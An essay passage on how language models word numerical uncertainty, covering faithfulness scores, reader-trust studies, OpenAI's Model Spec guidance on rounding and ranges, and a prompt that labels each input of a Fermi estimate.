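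Researchers have since built on this measure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's intrinsic confidence in an answer as the share of its repeated answers that do not contradict it. This is a form of agreement confidence. Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. For a response with *L* sentences, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the faithfulness score as

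$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_l - \text{confidence}_l\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives an opening year for a bridge, and 8 of 20 repeated answers contradict it, so its confidence in that year is 0.6. If it states the year flatly (decisiveness 1), it scores 0.6. If it writes "I think" and readers take that as 0.6, it scores 1. If it writes "I really have no idea, but perhaps" and readers take that as 0.1, it scores 0.5. Too much hedging therefore lowers the score, as does too little.

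To compare models, researchers average the score within each confidence band and then across the bands, so that a model doesn't score well just because it is usually confident. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

Those scores are worse than they look. If a model's confidence spans the whole scale, stating every answer without hedging scores 0.5. Describing every answer as a toss-up (decisiveness 0.5) scores 0.75, even though the wording carries no information. A rise in this score could therefore come from hedging every answer equally. *MetaFaith* (2025), a systematic study of faithful wording, also computes the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which doesn't reward such uniform hedging.

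Training can make a model's hedges better reflect how much its answers vary. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that models often give different answers to the same question but rarely hedge any of them, or hedge in ways that do not reflect the variation. They add hedges to samples of a model's own answers and train the model on the result, aiming to change how it words its answers but not which answers it gives. They report that the method also works when the model expresses its uncertainty as a number.

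All of this is about factual questions, and applying the measure to estimates exposes two weaknesses. The first is that it is unclear what counts as a contradiction. If the model answers the shower question with 3 million litres once and 4 million another time, a strict judge would call the answers contradictory, and nearly every estimate would then look like a wild guess. A lenient judge would call them consistent, and the model would look certain. Stating a range largely avoids the problem, because 4 million does not contradict "between 1.4 and 7 million". The model can then state the range quite firmly, because the range already expresses the doubt.

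The second, more serious weakness is that a model's intrinsic confidence can be close to 1 when its estimate is badly wrong, because small models repeat most of their error on a Fermi problem in every answer. The most faithful wording would then state the wrong number without a hedge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* explicitly distinguishes faithfulness from calibration against the facts. Faithful wording would warn the reader about a recalled number such as an invented birthday, which changes from one attempt to the next, but often not about an estimate. The hedge on an estimate therefore has to come from the uncertainty of its inputs.

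### How readers take confident, long and precise answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far readers trust answers from language models. UC Irvine's summary of the research (2025) describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think they know. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

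Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimated how accurate a language model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were changed to reflect the model's confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so readers respond to well-chosen hedges.

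The result about length suggests a problem with the third version of the shower estimate, which is by far the longest. A reader might trust it because it looks thorough, without checking its inputs. The experiments used questions with right or wrong answers, so they can't show whether a list of assumptions makes readers more careful or only more impressed. A fair test would compare the third version with an explanation of the same length that has no range or labels.

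Digits also affect trust. Readers tend to take a round number as approximate and an unrounded one as exact, even without a hedge. Adding "about" changes little for a round number but makes an unrounded one seem less exact, without telling readers how inexact it is. *Natural language of uncertainty numeric hedge words* (Ferson, 2014) examines what such words imply numerically, using the example of a patient whose headache has lasted "about 7 days". A doctor might reasonably take that to mean six to eight days. A reader who gave "about 3 million litres" a similar margin would expect 2.6 to 3.4 million, a small part of the actual range.

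In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft recommends matching a number's precision to how well the system performs, because overly precise numbers can inflate users' expectations. Seven digits are still reasonable for a recalled count, such as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle, but the last few digits of the shower estimate come only from multiplying a census figure by guesses.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

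The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty whenever it would or should change what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). Warnings should be more explicit when the doubt or the stakes are greater. The document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this ranking puts giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

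Two of the document's examples show why recalled and calculated values need different wording. An MD5 hash is a 32-character string that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may state it plainly, and the document treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. The questions are identical in form, so the model can follow this guidance only if it can tell which hash it has memorised.

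According to the document, a model that is unsure of a number should give a round figure with a word such as "about", or a range when appropriate. For example, if asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127".

Another example undercuts that rule. The question is about the population of Paraguay, and the approved answer is "approximately 6,972,807", which the model found by searching the web. The 2022 census figure, 6,109,644, is rejected as out of date. The approved figure is 14% higher, and three years of population growth would explain only a small part of that difference. Because the sources disagree so much, "about 7 million" with a date and a note on the disagreement would be a better answer than seven digits.

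Under the document, models should also not give percentages or confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them. By default, a model would leave out the "90% chance" in the third shower estimate. The approved range of 100–150 species has no stated confidence level, so it is unclear whether a true value of 160 would count against it. Models' ranges are also narrower when nobody requests a confidence level. Someone who needs to rely on an estimate is better off asking for a 90% range.

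This wording may have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision on 18 August 2026 that removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Models may also fail to follow the guidance. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target and does not claim that its models follow it perfectly. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with 596 test prompts, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts cover 225 separate points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so these totals are weak evidence of how often a model rounds an uncertain number. A grader guided by the Paraguay example might also accept digits that the evidence does not support.

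### A prompt that labels each input

The third version of the shower estimate separates known inputs from assumed ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried a prompt that makes a model do this, as part of the experiments in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The model has to give every quantity one of three labels:

- KNOWN, if it is confident of the value.
- BOUNDED, if it isn't. It then gives a low and a high value that it can defend and uses their geometric middle.
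- DROP, if it can't even do that. It then has to restructure the estimate to avoid that quantity.

In the shower example, the census population would be KNOWN. The length of a shower would be BOUNDED between 4 and 16 minutes, which gives an estimate of √(4 × 16) = 8 minutes. If the model could not bound the number of showers per person, it would have to DROP that quantity and might start instead from the town's total household water use and the share that goes to showers. The prompt also calls for a check by an independent route.

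They tested this prompt only as one of five that they rotated among a team of five small open models. The other four told the model to multiply a chain of factors, adjust a known quantity of the same kind, narrow down an upper and a lower bound, or work backwards from the units. Compared with a team that used one prompt throughout, the mixture reduced the average error by 0.104 orders of magnitude, or 4.6%. The reduction had a *p*-value of 0.022, which rose to 0.089 after a correction for the six comparisons in the planned analysis. When they combined the team's answers by median instead of geometric mean, the corrected *p*-value was 0.306.

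The trial doesn't establish that the mixture helps, and it can't show what the labels contribute. The format may also have weakened the labels, because here too the models had to write the final number first, so a model that labelled an input DROP had already given its answer. A better trial would have the model label the inputs before it writes the number.

The result also concerns only the accuracy of the final number. Correct labels could help a reader find a bad assumption even if they never improved the estimate. But if a model labels a misremembered population KNOWN, the reader will look for the mistake elsewhere.

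### The burden of a range and the cost of a wrong figure

Many people who ask for a number want only the number. A range takes longer to read and leaves them to decide how to use it. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday conversation, cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. OpenAI says the update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing". Microsoft lists both overly uncertain and overly certain language as pitfalls.

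Hedging can also reduce credibility. Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that members of the public tended to see scientists who admitted uncertainty about a risk as honest but perhaps incompetent, and that many assumed scientists ought to know the answer. A developer whose model gives ranges could lose users to one whose model gives confident single figures.

A model can avoid being wrong by giving a range so wide that it excludes nothing, but scoring ranges for width as well as misses remedies this. Vague wording is much harder to check. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, climate scientists have suffered from forecasts so imprecise that people could read more confidence into them than the forecasters intended. The article contrasts experts whose confidence readers should discount with experts who know how much they know. Readers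 can't tell which kind they are dealing with unless the experts state their confidence explicitly and there is a record to compare it with.

Whether the longer answer is worth giving depends on the stakes. Suppose it takes a reader one extra minute, and acting on a badly wrong figure wastes an hour. The longer answer is then worthwhile if it prevents such a mistake more than once in 60 uses. That seems likely for Fermi problems, where the small models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments missed by more than a factor of 100 on at least 30% of questions, but very unlikely for the height of a famous mountain. The threshold is far lower than 1 in 60 for a figure that someone will put in a budget or a published report, because other people will copy the number without its context, as they did with the 66.5 billion postcards.

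Stating uncertainty burdens the reader mostly by adding length, and a model can keep it short without dropping the range. "About 3 million litres a day, probably between 1.4 and 7 million" fits on one line. For a reader who will act on the figure, the model should replace "probably" with the probability, 90%. It can list the inputs afterwards for readers who want them. If there is room for only one, it should give the assumed shower length, which accounts for about 70% of the variance.
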